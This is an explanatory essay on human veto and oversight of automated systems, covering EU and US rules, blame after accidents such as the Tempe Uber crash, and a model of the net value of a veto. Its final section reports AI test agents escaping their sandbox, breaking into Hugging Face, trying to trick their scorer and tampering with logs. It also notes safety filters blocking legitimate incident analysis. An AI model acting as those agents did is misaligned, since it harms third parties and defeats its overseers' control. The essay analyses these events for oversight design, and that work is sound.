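Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

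The article doesn't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though separate provisions cover systems for public authorities.

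A veto alone would not satisfy Article 14. The pump operator's button covers the last ability and part of the fourth, but she would also need training, readable evidence and enough time to use it. The Act's recitals list systems that monitor water pressure as safety components in critical infrastructure, so her program could well be high-risk. The article sets no minimum time, and Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to define effectiveness. Chiodo and colleagues add that the law doesn't distinguish people who can only stop a system from those who can shape its output. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which rules out a veto design. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

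In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published guidance on oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. The guidance offers no legal interpretation, but its definitions are stricter than Article 14 in one respect, because they depend on results. Under these definitions, oversight is meaningful if it improves the system's decisions and effective if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, so a veto that nobody has shown to prevent harm would not qualify.

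Under that standard, the oversight of the attentive supervisor in the earlier example could be meaningful at a station that supplies a hospital and not at one that fills a reservoir, although she knows and does the same things at both. She helps only if a missed veto does at least a little over three times as much harm as a wrong one. The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were acting by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

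The United States regulates autonomous weapons through Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, a version Military Times still cited as the governing text in September 2026. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that people can exercise this judgment when they decide where, when and why to use a weapon, and that it doesn't require manual control of each shot.

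A veto can therefore be part of a lawful design under the directive. It is not always necessary, and it is not sufficient, because the weapon also has to pass testing and legal review and its operators need training. A veto reduces scrutiny in one situation. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but the directive exempts weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks if a supervising operator can intervene. This resembles the effect Green describes, since the operator's presence relaxes the review whether or not she has time to judge. The exemption is still defensible for weapons that mostly shoot at missiles.

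The United Nations has not agreed on a rule for human oversight of autonomous weapons. A group of government experts in Geneva has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a treaty conference in November 2026. Its 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states could ensure partly by limiting a weapon's targets, area and time of operation. Under that wording, a veto would be one possible measure among several, and a ten-second veto window over an unrestricted weapon would probably not be enough. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block the draft.

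### Is approval too slow?

Some military officials think requiring approval for every action takes too much time. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who told a Senate committee in 2020 that the US military should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that it could decide "at the speed of relevance". In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

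There is a good case against requiring human approval when the target is an incoming weapon. A missile 30 kilometres from a ship, flying at 300 metres per second, arrives in 100 seconds. If approval takes two minutes, a ship that must wait for it can't defend itself in time, and the people aboard may die because of a rule meant to protect others.

The case is weaker for attacks on fixed targets such as buildings. According to an article in War on the Rocks, US forces reportedly made 1,000 strikes in 24 hours during the 2026 war with Iran, or about 86 seconds per targeting decision. But that figure is the average interval between strikes. Fifty teams dividing the targets equally could have spent 72 minutes on each one, and longer if they had started before the war. The military chooses how many reviewers to assign, so the tempo alone doesn't prove that careful approval was impossible.

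The same article concludes that armed forces can't keep their current form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. In British practice, it explains, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. For example, a lawful strike on a commander might wreck secret ceasefire talks he has joined, and no fixed rule settles whether to go ahead. The article proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgements to reserve for people, and that a second AI challenge the first one's recommendations. Using a second AI could save time, but like any second reviewer, it would need independent evidence.

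DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would stop classifying systems by whether a person is in or on the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car but on the loop if it is keeping a distance, so the label depends on how the process is defined. The label also sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement. He would make meaningful human control the Pentagon's standard for targeting and let people exercise it at several stages, a position close to that of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. This avoids the delay of approving every action, but control then depends more on the rules and tests before deployment.

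In September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US House body that holds hearings but can't pass laws, that formal approval is not enough either. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. According to Military Times, she wanted tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt a system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to consider how a system fails and whether anyone can audit it afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is.

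The witnesses also wanted the Pentagon to collect evidence. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that its annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. US investigators said American forces had probably fired it, but the Pentagon has not published their findings or established publicly whether AI helped select the target. The school had been there for years and had its own website, so there had been time to check the location before the war. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general had reported that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm.

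## Who is blamed when the veto is not used

When a supervisor lets a wrong action through, people often blame her first because she could have stopped it. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that such blame often falls on someone who had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

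The argument is that designers move most of the control into an automated system, but responsibility stays with the nearest person, as under the US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. When something goes wrong, the public then blames that person and pays less attention to the designers, managers and regulators who limited what she could do.

### Elish's cases

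At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. They had no instrument that showed the water level directly, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

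In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Under that standard, if the crew then can't cope, only the crew is counted as having failed.

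The same reasoning could apply to a veto window. If the utility's contract specifies a 30-second countdown and the counter runs for 30 seconds, the program has met its specification, and a missed veto looks like the operator's error alone.

Elish writes about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. Her evidence, largely from headlines and official reports, shows that operators took much of the public blame. It shows less clearly that the makers escaped blame, because the reports also described faults in design and management. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see that it had malfunctioned. By the time the story became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

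### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove itself unless its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, took over, so she was on the loop. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning fault.

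| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her several times as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
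| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she was crossing.

Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the driver to step in during that second. This was close to a veto window in reverse, because the car would do nothing unless she acted, and it didn't alert her when the second began.

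When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation from the published speeds and the measured grip of the road suggests that full braking from the start of that second would have stopped the car just short of Herzberg if the brakes had responded instantly. With a lag of 0.3 seconds, it would have hit her at about 19 mph instead of 39.

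Uber had also turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre's test with a dummy supported its finding.

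### The facts against the driver

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. Uber prohibited phone use and had trained drivers to watch for jaywalkers. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she hadn't.

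The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Liang and colleagues report an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, which falls within that range. Some attentive drivers might therefore have braked too late to stop, but they would probably have hit her at a lower speed. Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death, unlike a supervisor whose window closes before anyone could react.

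The investigators named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes. They also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross the road where she did while impaired by drugs.

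Uber had good reason to expect inattention. In less than a year, it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked the video from the driver-facing cameras. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. After the crash, it brought back the second employee, installed cameras that detect when a driver looks away, and removed the one-second delay. These changes show that Uber could have done more earlier, but they don't excuse the driver for watching television at work.

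### How the criminal cases ended

Elish recounts that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so another county reviewed the case. A year after the crash, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a letter that she had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Jones Day (2019), a law firm, notes that she gave no further explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether she thought the evidence was too weak or thought Arizona's criminal law didn't cover what Uber had done.

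Fortune (2019) reports that Polk also asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. According to Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year's self-driving car death*, Polk had doubts about what the collision video showed. The footage looks very dark, which seems to support Vasquez's statement that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". But federal investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further there than the video suggests.

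Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her place could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That is a strong defence if the driver had only the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but a weaker one if watching the road would have given her two seconds or more.

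Chiodo and colleagues describe Vasquez as a scapegoat and claim that both criminal and civil liability fell on her. The claim about civil liability doesn't fit Fortune's report that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. By settling, Uber did not leave its driver to face the family's claim alone, although a settlement isn't a finding of fault. The Tempe crash is therefore a partial example of a moral crumple zone. Only Vasquez received a criminal sentence for a death that Uber's decisions had contributed to, but she had more control than Elish's definition suggests and made little use of it.

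### How people divide blame in experiments

Experiments can separate the driver's conduct from the machine's, which real crashes don't do. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described crashes that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control of the car. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

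A missed veto usually involves errors by both the program and the supervisor. The result supports Elish's claim for these cases but limits it for others, since people did blame the machine when it alone erred. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers when both had erred. However, their participants read short descriptions, while jurors hear weeks of evidence about how a company designed its product.

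Studies of doctors compare following a machine with overruling it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, published in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed:

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
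| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |
| The same, and half of the AI's alarms are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it much more harshly when an AI had been right. Telling participants the AI's false-alarm rate removed this difference. In a second scenario, about a missed cancer, participants again judged the radiologist more harshly for overruling the AI, but telling them the false-alarm rate made no significant difference.

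*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, an earlier experiment with about 2,000 US adults, found a similar advantage in following an AI's advice. Doctors could reduce their risk of liability by accepting a recommendation of standard care, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave them no similar protection.

### When a jury holds the maker liable

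Courts sometimes hold the maker responsible. In 2019, a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. In February 2026, the trial judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

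This verdict counts against a strong version of Elish's third step, since the jury held the driver twice as responsible as Tesla but still made Tesla pay about $243 million. The verdict fits a weaker version, in which the person nearest the controls takes most of the blame even when others pay. It is also only one verdict, and in 2023 two California juries found for Tesla in other Autopilot crash cases.

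Time may partly explain the difference between these outcomes and the first reactions in Tempe. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a widely publicised accident, when little is known about the design. The Florida jury met six years after the crash and heard evidence about Tesla's design and marketing. But Polk had a year and still cleared Uber, so time alone isn't enough for authorities to hold companies responsible. Civil and criminal cases also differ in what the accuser must prove.

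### What expected blame does to supervisors

The usual argument for holding a supervisor responsible is that she may check more carefully if she expects blame. The evidence described earlier is mixed. Imposing accountability reduced errors among students but made no significant difference among airline pilots.

Blame can also make an operator veto more often without improving her judgment. In the earlier example with 2% wrong actions and a d′ of 3, an operator who treats both errors as equally bad misses about 8 of the 20 wrong actions in every 1,000 and stops 2 or 3 correct ones. If her employer punishes a missed veto 49 times as severely as a wrong one, she does best to veto more readily, missing only 1 wrong action but stopping about 65 correct ones. This benefits the public only if a missed veto does at least nine times as much harm as a wrong one.

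Doctors describe a similar response to the threat of lawsuits. When Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties for a 2005 paper, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. Doctors who wanted limits on lawsuits had a reason to exaggerate, so the true share may be lower.

Expected blame can also discourage a veto holder from using her veto. She shares the mistake with the program if she lets a wrong shutdown proceed, but if she blocks a correct one, she alone overruled a machine that was right, which participants judged most harshly in the radiology experiment. Staying silent may therefore be safest for her even when she has doubts. Under prior approval, the equivalent is to approve the shutdown and record that she relied on the program's recommendation. An employer could reduce this pressure by publishing how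 often the program is wrong, though the cancer version of the experiment suggests that this won't always work.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they must explain how they decided to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. Blame after an accident is different, because people start from the bad outcome and look for who caused it. A utility could apply the research by reviewing a random sample of the operator's decisions, including the good ones, and asking which readings she checked.

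### A fair opportunity to use the veto

These findings support blaming a person for a missed veto only if she had a fair chance to use it, with enough time, usable evidence, a working stop command and a manageable workload.

In the earlier model, a 10-second window lets 80% of wrong actions through, so an operator who misses one has done as well as most people could under that design. The Patriot crews of 2003 could offer a similar defense, because the Army had trained them to trust the system and fire early.

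The limit doesn't excuse an operator who watches television through a 30-second countdown, because she had an opportunity to veto the action and wasted it. If her employer knew that bored people stop paying attention, that adds to its responsibility without removing hers. A jury that must divide responsibility into percentages can hide this, because increasing one party's share reduces what is left for the other.

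Even when no supervisor had a fair chance to stop a wrong action, somebody chose a design that would let it through. At the utility, the manager made that choice by setting the window at 10 seconds and deciding how many programs one person would watch. Chiodo and colleagues hold that designers remain responsible for building in safeguards, even against a supervisor who acts maliciously. They also point out that the supervisor's contribution is easiest to identify when she can only accept or stop the machine's output, and hardest when she and the machine work closely together. A design that gives her very little influence can therefore also make her the easiest person to blame.

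Designers are hard to blame because there are so many of them. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which programmers, managers and executives each contribute a little and nobody seems responsible for the result. Courts can still make organisations pay. Chiodo and colleagues suggest a model from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show whose asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the employers.

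Dividing the cost of an accident doesn't identify who should have chosen a better design. Tracing responsibility to a person who understands the system is meant to do that. A company could assign that responsibility in advance by having a named manager approve the length of the veto window, the operator's workload and the test results that justify them. If a wrong action then went through, investigators could compare what the operator did with what the manager had assumed the operator could do.

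## Whether a human veto adds safety to automated defence against rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control. If one breaks into a company's network, it may work faster than the human defenders, and it doesn't need to rest. Defenders are therefore tempted to let their own AI disconnect computers, cancel passwords and shut down programs by default, with a person able only to veto these actions.

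In automated defence against rogue AI, the alternative to a human veto is usually a defensive AI that acts alone, because the company has already decided that waiting for approval would take too long. The veto makes the defence safer only if it prevents more harm by stopping wrong actions than it causes by blocking or delaying right ones.

### How fast the Hugging Face break-in moved

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and searched other companies' servers for the test's answers, which nobody had told them to do. The times below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging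 Face*.

| 2026, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected service offline; it resumes cyber tests two days later |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed leak from Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action by the agents |
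| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents' last recorded action came about 58 hours after the first confirmed leak, once Hugging Face had cut their network access. It took another week to learn whose agents they were. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, because the attacker had used them.

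Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including preparations on other organisations' machines. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about five a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). At that rate, they could have taken two or three more actions during a 30-second veto window and about 320 during an hour's delay. These are averages, though, and a single action can matter more than the thousand before it. According to Willison, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of its servers.

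The long delays happened because people did not recognise how serious the signs were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with flagging the intrusion. But noze reports that the alerts were not rated as severe as they should have been, and the agents had most of a weekend to spread. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

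At OpenAI, five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the test runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys and credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

The alert of 27 June is a harder case for supporters of a veto. The staff on call investigated it, traced it to the test and advised that the test could continue. If a defensive AI had announced that it would stop the test in 30 seconds, the same staff might well have vetoed the shutdown. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping that test might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI later ran others.

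The incident is therefore good evidence that people can take hours or days to contain rogue agents, and a good argument for some automatic response. But it doesn't show that a 30-second veto would have been too slow.

### The net value of a veto

A simple model compares a defensive AI with a veto to the same AI without one. The net value of the veto for each action the AI announces is:

p·h·L − (1−p)·f·D − (1−p)·K

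As before, p is the share of announced actions that are wrong, h is the chance that the supervisor vetoes a wrong action, and f is the chance that the supervisor vetoes a right one. L is the harm a wrong action does, such as cutting off a healthy computer that a hospital needs. D is the harm of blocking a right action, which leaves an intruder in place. K is the harm of delaying a right action while the window is open.

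The first term is the harm the veto prevents, and the other two are the harm it causes. Delaying a wrong action does no harm, so K applies only to right ones.

Suppose a wrong action does harm L = 100, vetoing a right action does harm D = 50, and the supervisor vetoes 1% of right actions. In the earlier model of the veto window, she stopped 20% of wrong actions with a 10-second window and 54% with a 30-second one. If delay does no harm, the 10-second window increases expected harm by about 0.3 per action when 1% of actions are wrong (0.495 − 0.2) and reduces it by about 0.5 when 5% are wrong (1.0 − 0.475). The table adds the 30-second window and a harm from delay of 1, a hundredth of L.

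| Share of actions that are wrong | h = 0.2, K = 0 | h = 0.54, K = 0 | h = 0.2, K = 1 | h = 0.54, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.3 | about 0 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

If delay does no harm, the weaker veto helps only when more than about 2.4% of actions are wrong, and the stronger one only when more than about 0.9% are. A veto therefore helps most when the defensive AI is new or unreliable. As the AI improves, the same veto can start to do harm even if the supervisor is as attentive as ever, because nearly all the actions she stops are now correct.

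K matters so much because it applies to every right action, while the veto helps only with the few wrong ones that the supervisor catches. K also grows with the length of the window. Suppose 5% of actions are wrong and each second of delay adds 0.05 to K. A 10-second window then roughly breaks even, while a 30-second window gains 0.8 per action because the supervisor catches so many more errors. At 0.06 a second, only the 30-second window is still worthwhile, and at 0.08 neither is. So with these figures, a company that can't wait 30 seconds should let the AI act alone rather than use a 10-second window.

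The same figures show why defenders are reluctant to require approval. At 0.05 units of harm per second, waiting an hour for someone to approve a correct action does 180 units of harm, which is more than a wrong action would do.

Real harm won't build up this evenly. An intruder may achieve nothing for hours and then find a password that gives access to everything, so the average harm per second can be a very poor estimate for the moment that matters.

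People who worry about rogue AI are most likely to disagree with everyone else about the value of D. If 5% of actions are wrong, K is zero and the supervisor stops 54% of the wrong actions, the veto is worth having as long as D is below about 280, or nearly three times L. The damage at Hugging Face was expensive but recoverable. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets related to the test. The company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS, a security training organisation.

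Someone who expects a rogue AI to copy itself where nobody can shut it down would set D much higher. If D were 5,000, the veto would do more harm than good even if the supervisor blocked only one right action in 1,000. But someone who expects the defensive AI to cut power to a city by mistake would raise L just as much. The model can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that high stakes alone are not an argument for or against a veto.

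### What even a weak veto can do

The model treats each action separately, which understates the veto's value if the defensive AI repeats its errors. Suppose it mistakes a routine software update for an attack and starts disconnecting all 100 computers that installed it, one after another. If the supervisor has a 20% chance of spotting the mistake each time, four computers go offline on average before she stops one. If her veto also suspends the rule behind the action, the other 96 stay online, so a veto that stops 20% of single errors prevents 96% of the harm. If all of the AI's errors came in runs like this, the veto would produce a gain of almost 0.5 per action at p = 1% instead of a loss of 0.3.

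This depends on her having an independent chance of catching the error each time, but the same false evidence may convince her every time. If she always recognises one kind of error in five and never recognises the other four, she still stops 20% of errors on average, but most runs continue to the end. If the AI announces all 100 disconnections at once, she has one veto window instead of 100.

She could also learn of the error without a veto window, because the owners of the first few computers would phone to complain. To save the rest, she needs only a switch that suspends the AI. The switch gives her much of the window's benefit without delaying correct actions, though the first few computers still go offline.

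Another argument for a human veto is that people and AI systems fail for different reasons, so a person may catch what a second AI would miss. Hugging Face's investigation includes an example, although it did not involve a veto. When staff asked leading commercial AI models to analyse records of the attack, the models' safety rules blocked the requests because the rules couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from launching one. A company that relied on one such model to check another could have found both unavailable at once. The staff recognised the problem and switched to a model they could run on their own servers.

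If a human supervisor sees only the defensive AI's summary, an intruder who has misled the AI has probably misled her too. For her failures to be independent of the AI's, she needs at least one reading that doesn't pass through it, much as the officers at NORAD needed raw data from the radars.

Finally, a veto preserves human authority to shut the system down. A supervisor who uses her veto now and then knows where the button is and whether it works, and her colleagues are used to her having the authority to overrule the machine. If a company removes people from the process altogether, it may discover during a crisis that nobody is sure who is allowed to turn the AI off.

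But a company can keep that authority without a veto over each action. It can name the people who may suspend the defensive AI, give them a switch that doesn't depend on the AI, and hold drills. Authority also does little if people see no reason to use it. The staff on call on 27 June could presumably have had the test stopped, but they thought it unnecessary. And if people switch off a defensive AI during an attack, something else must then defend the network.

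### How a veto can make defence worse

One objection to a weak veto is that it makes managers delegate more. Mitchell and colleagues observe that people rarely ask whether effective oversight is possible in a given system. Suppose managers would let an unsupervised AI take only actions whose errors do 10 units of harm, but with a veto they also allow actions whose errors do 100. If 1% of actions are wrong and the supervisor stops a fifth of those, the expected harm is 0.1 units for each unsupervised action and 0.8 for each of the more dangerous actions that managers allow because of the veto. Green found the same problem in government policies on algorithms.

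Delegating more actions may also stop more attacks, so it isn't always a mistake. Managers can avoid the false assurance by deciding what to delegate as if the veto did not exist. If they want to rely on the veto, they can first measure h with planted errors. Both remedies require restraint from people who may be under pressure to automate, so the objection applies to many real companies, though not to well-run ones.

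Attackers can also target the supervisor, either by overloading her with more alerts than she can check or by persuading her to make the wrong decision. If overload stops her from checking anything, h and f both fall to zero, and her only effect is to delay the defensive AI's actions. Under prior approval, the same overload would stop the defence altogether, which is a good reason to prefer a veto in this setting.

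Persuasion is worse because it makes the veto harm the defence. If an attacker convinces the supervisor that justified disconnections are false alarms, and so raises f from 1% to 10%, a 30-second veto at p = 5% goes from gaining 2.2 per action to losing about 2. The attacker can do this by showing false evidence to one person, without access to the defensive AI.

There is some evidence that rogue agents would try to deceive a human supervisor. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their test, and that they tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents were involved in the period it examined. Their target was software, but a supervisor may rely on the same logs. Agents can also mislead people unintentionally. SANS reports that responders at Hugging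 Face had to sort through records full of the agents' own commentary and test code that looked like malicious software.

The company could block a defensive action only when two people object. If an attacker has persuaded each of them to veto 10% of right actions, and they judge independently, both will object to only 1%. They will also stop fewer wrong actions, 29% instead of 54%, but the veto again gains about 1 per action. This works only if the two see different evidence, because one forged log could otherwise persuade both. More simply, the company could make each veto expire after a few minutes unless somebody renews it, so one deception doesn't leave the intruder in place all weekend.

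The remaining objection is that any delay favours the attacker. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that a defence with a person at the "decide" step can run only at human speed, while an adversary may accept no such limit. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026.

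The piece also argues that there is little point in using the AI if a reviewer has to redo its work, and little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. This overlooks cases in which checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, an AI may need to compare millions of records to decide that an intruder controls a computer, while the reviewer may know at once that the "intruder" is a colleague running a planned test.

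The need for speed is a better argument against requiring human approval than against allowing a veto. The Zero Day Clock measures how quickly defenders must repair their software, but repairs take hours or days, so a 30-second veto window would add little delay. How quickly an intruder acts after getting in is more relevant. Security Magazine reports an attack by an AI agent that took less than an hour from start to finish. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Both figures come from companies that sell defences, but even if they are right, 30 seconds is only about a sixteenth of eight minutes.

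Even that is too long for some actions, for example when a program is already copying or deleting data. The company can then act at once and let the supervisor undo the action afterwards, provided she can. This removes K entirely, but the supervisor no longer has a veto.

### What security teams and governments do in 2026

Most of the agencies and companies that have described their plans for automatic defence sort actions by risk and automate the safest ones first.

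ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for automating cyber defence. Defenders estimate the risk of each defensive action and start with the lowest-risk ones, which often only advise a person and do not act on the system. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calls it an "inconvenient truth" that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers, because they must not break the systems they protect. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. He also wants more research on how to prove that an action is low-risk, for example by showing that a company knows every route its customers use to connect before it blocks the others.

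In the model's terms, the NCSC starts with actions for which L is small. Limiting automatic actions to ones that people can quickly reverse also lowers L, and Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece, makes this a condition for automating at all. When L is low enough, a veto can prevent very little loss, so the actions that are safest to automate are also the ones that least need a veto. For example, if L is only 5 and D is still 50, a supervisor who catches 54% of errors at p = 5% prevents an average loss of 0.14 per action but causes an average loss of 0.48 through wrong vetoes.

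The US Defense Department is moving in the same direction but has not got far. Brian Hermann, who runs cyber programmes at the Defense Information Systems Agency, wants to automate 75 to 80% of cyber defenders' daily work. MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80%* quotes him as saying automation can't always "have the man in the loop" when adversaries use AI. At first, people would review and approve each response rule an AI proposes. Later, some rules would take effect immediately. Hermann said the department is not yet ready to let AI make such decisions at scale, partly because an adversary might poison or hijack the AI.

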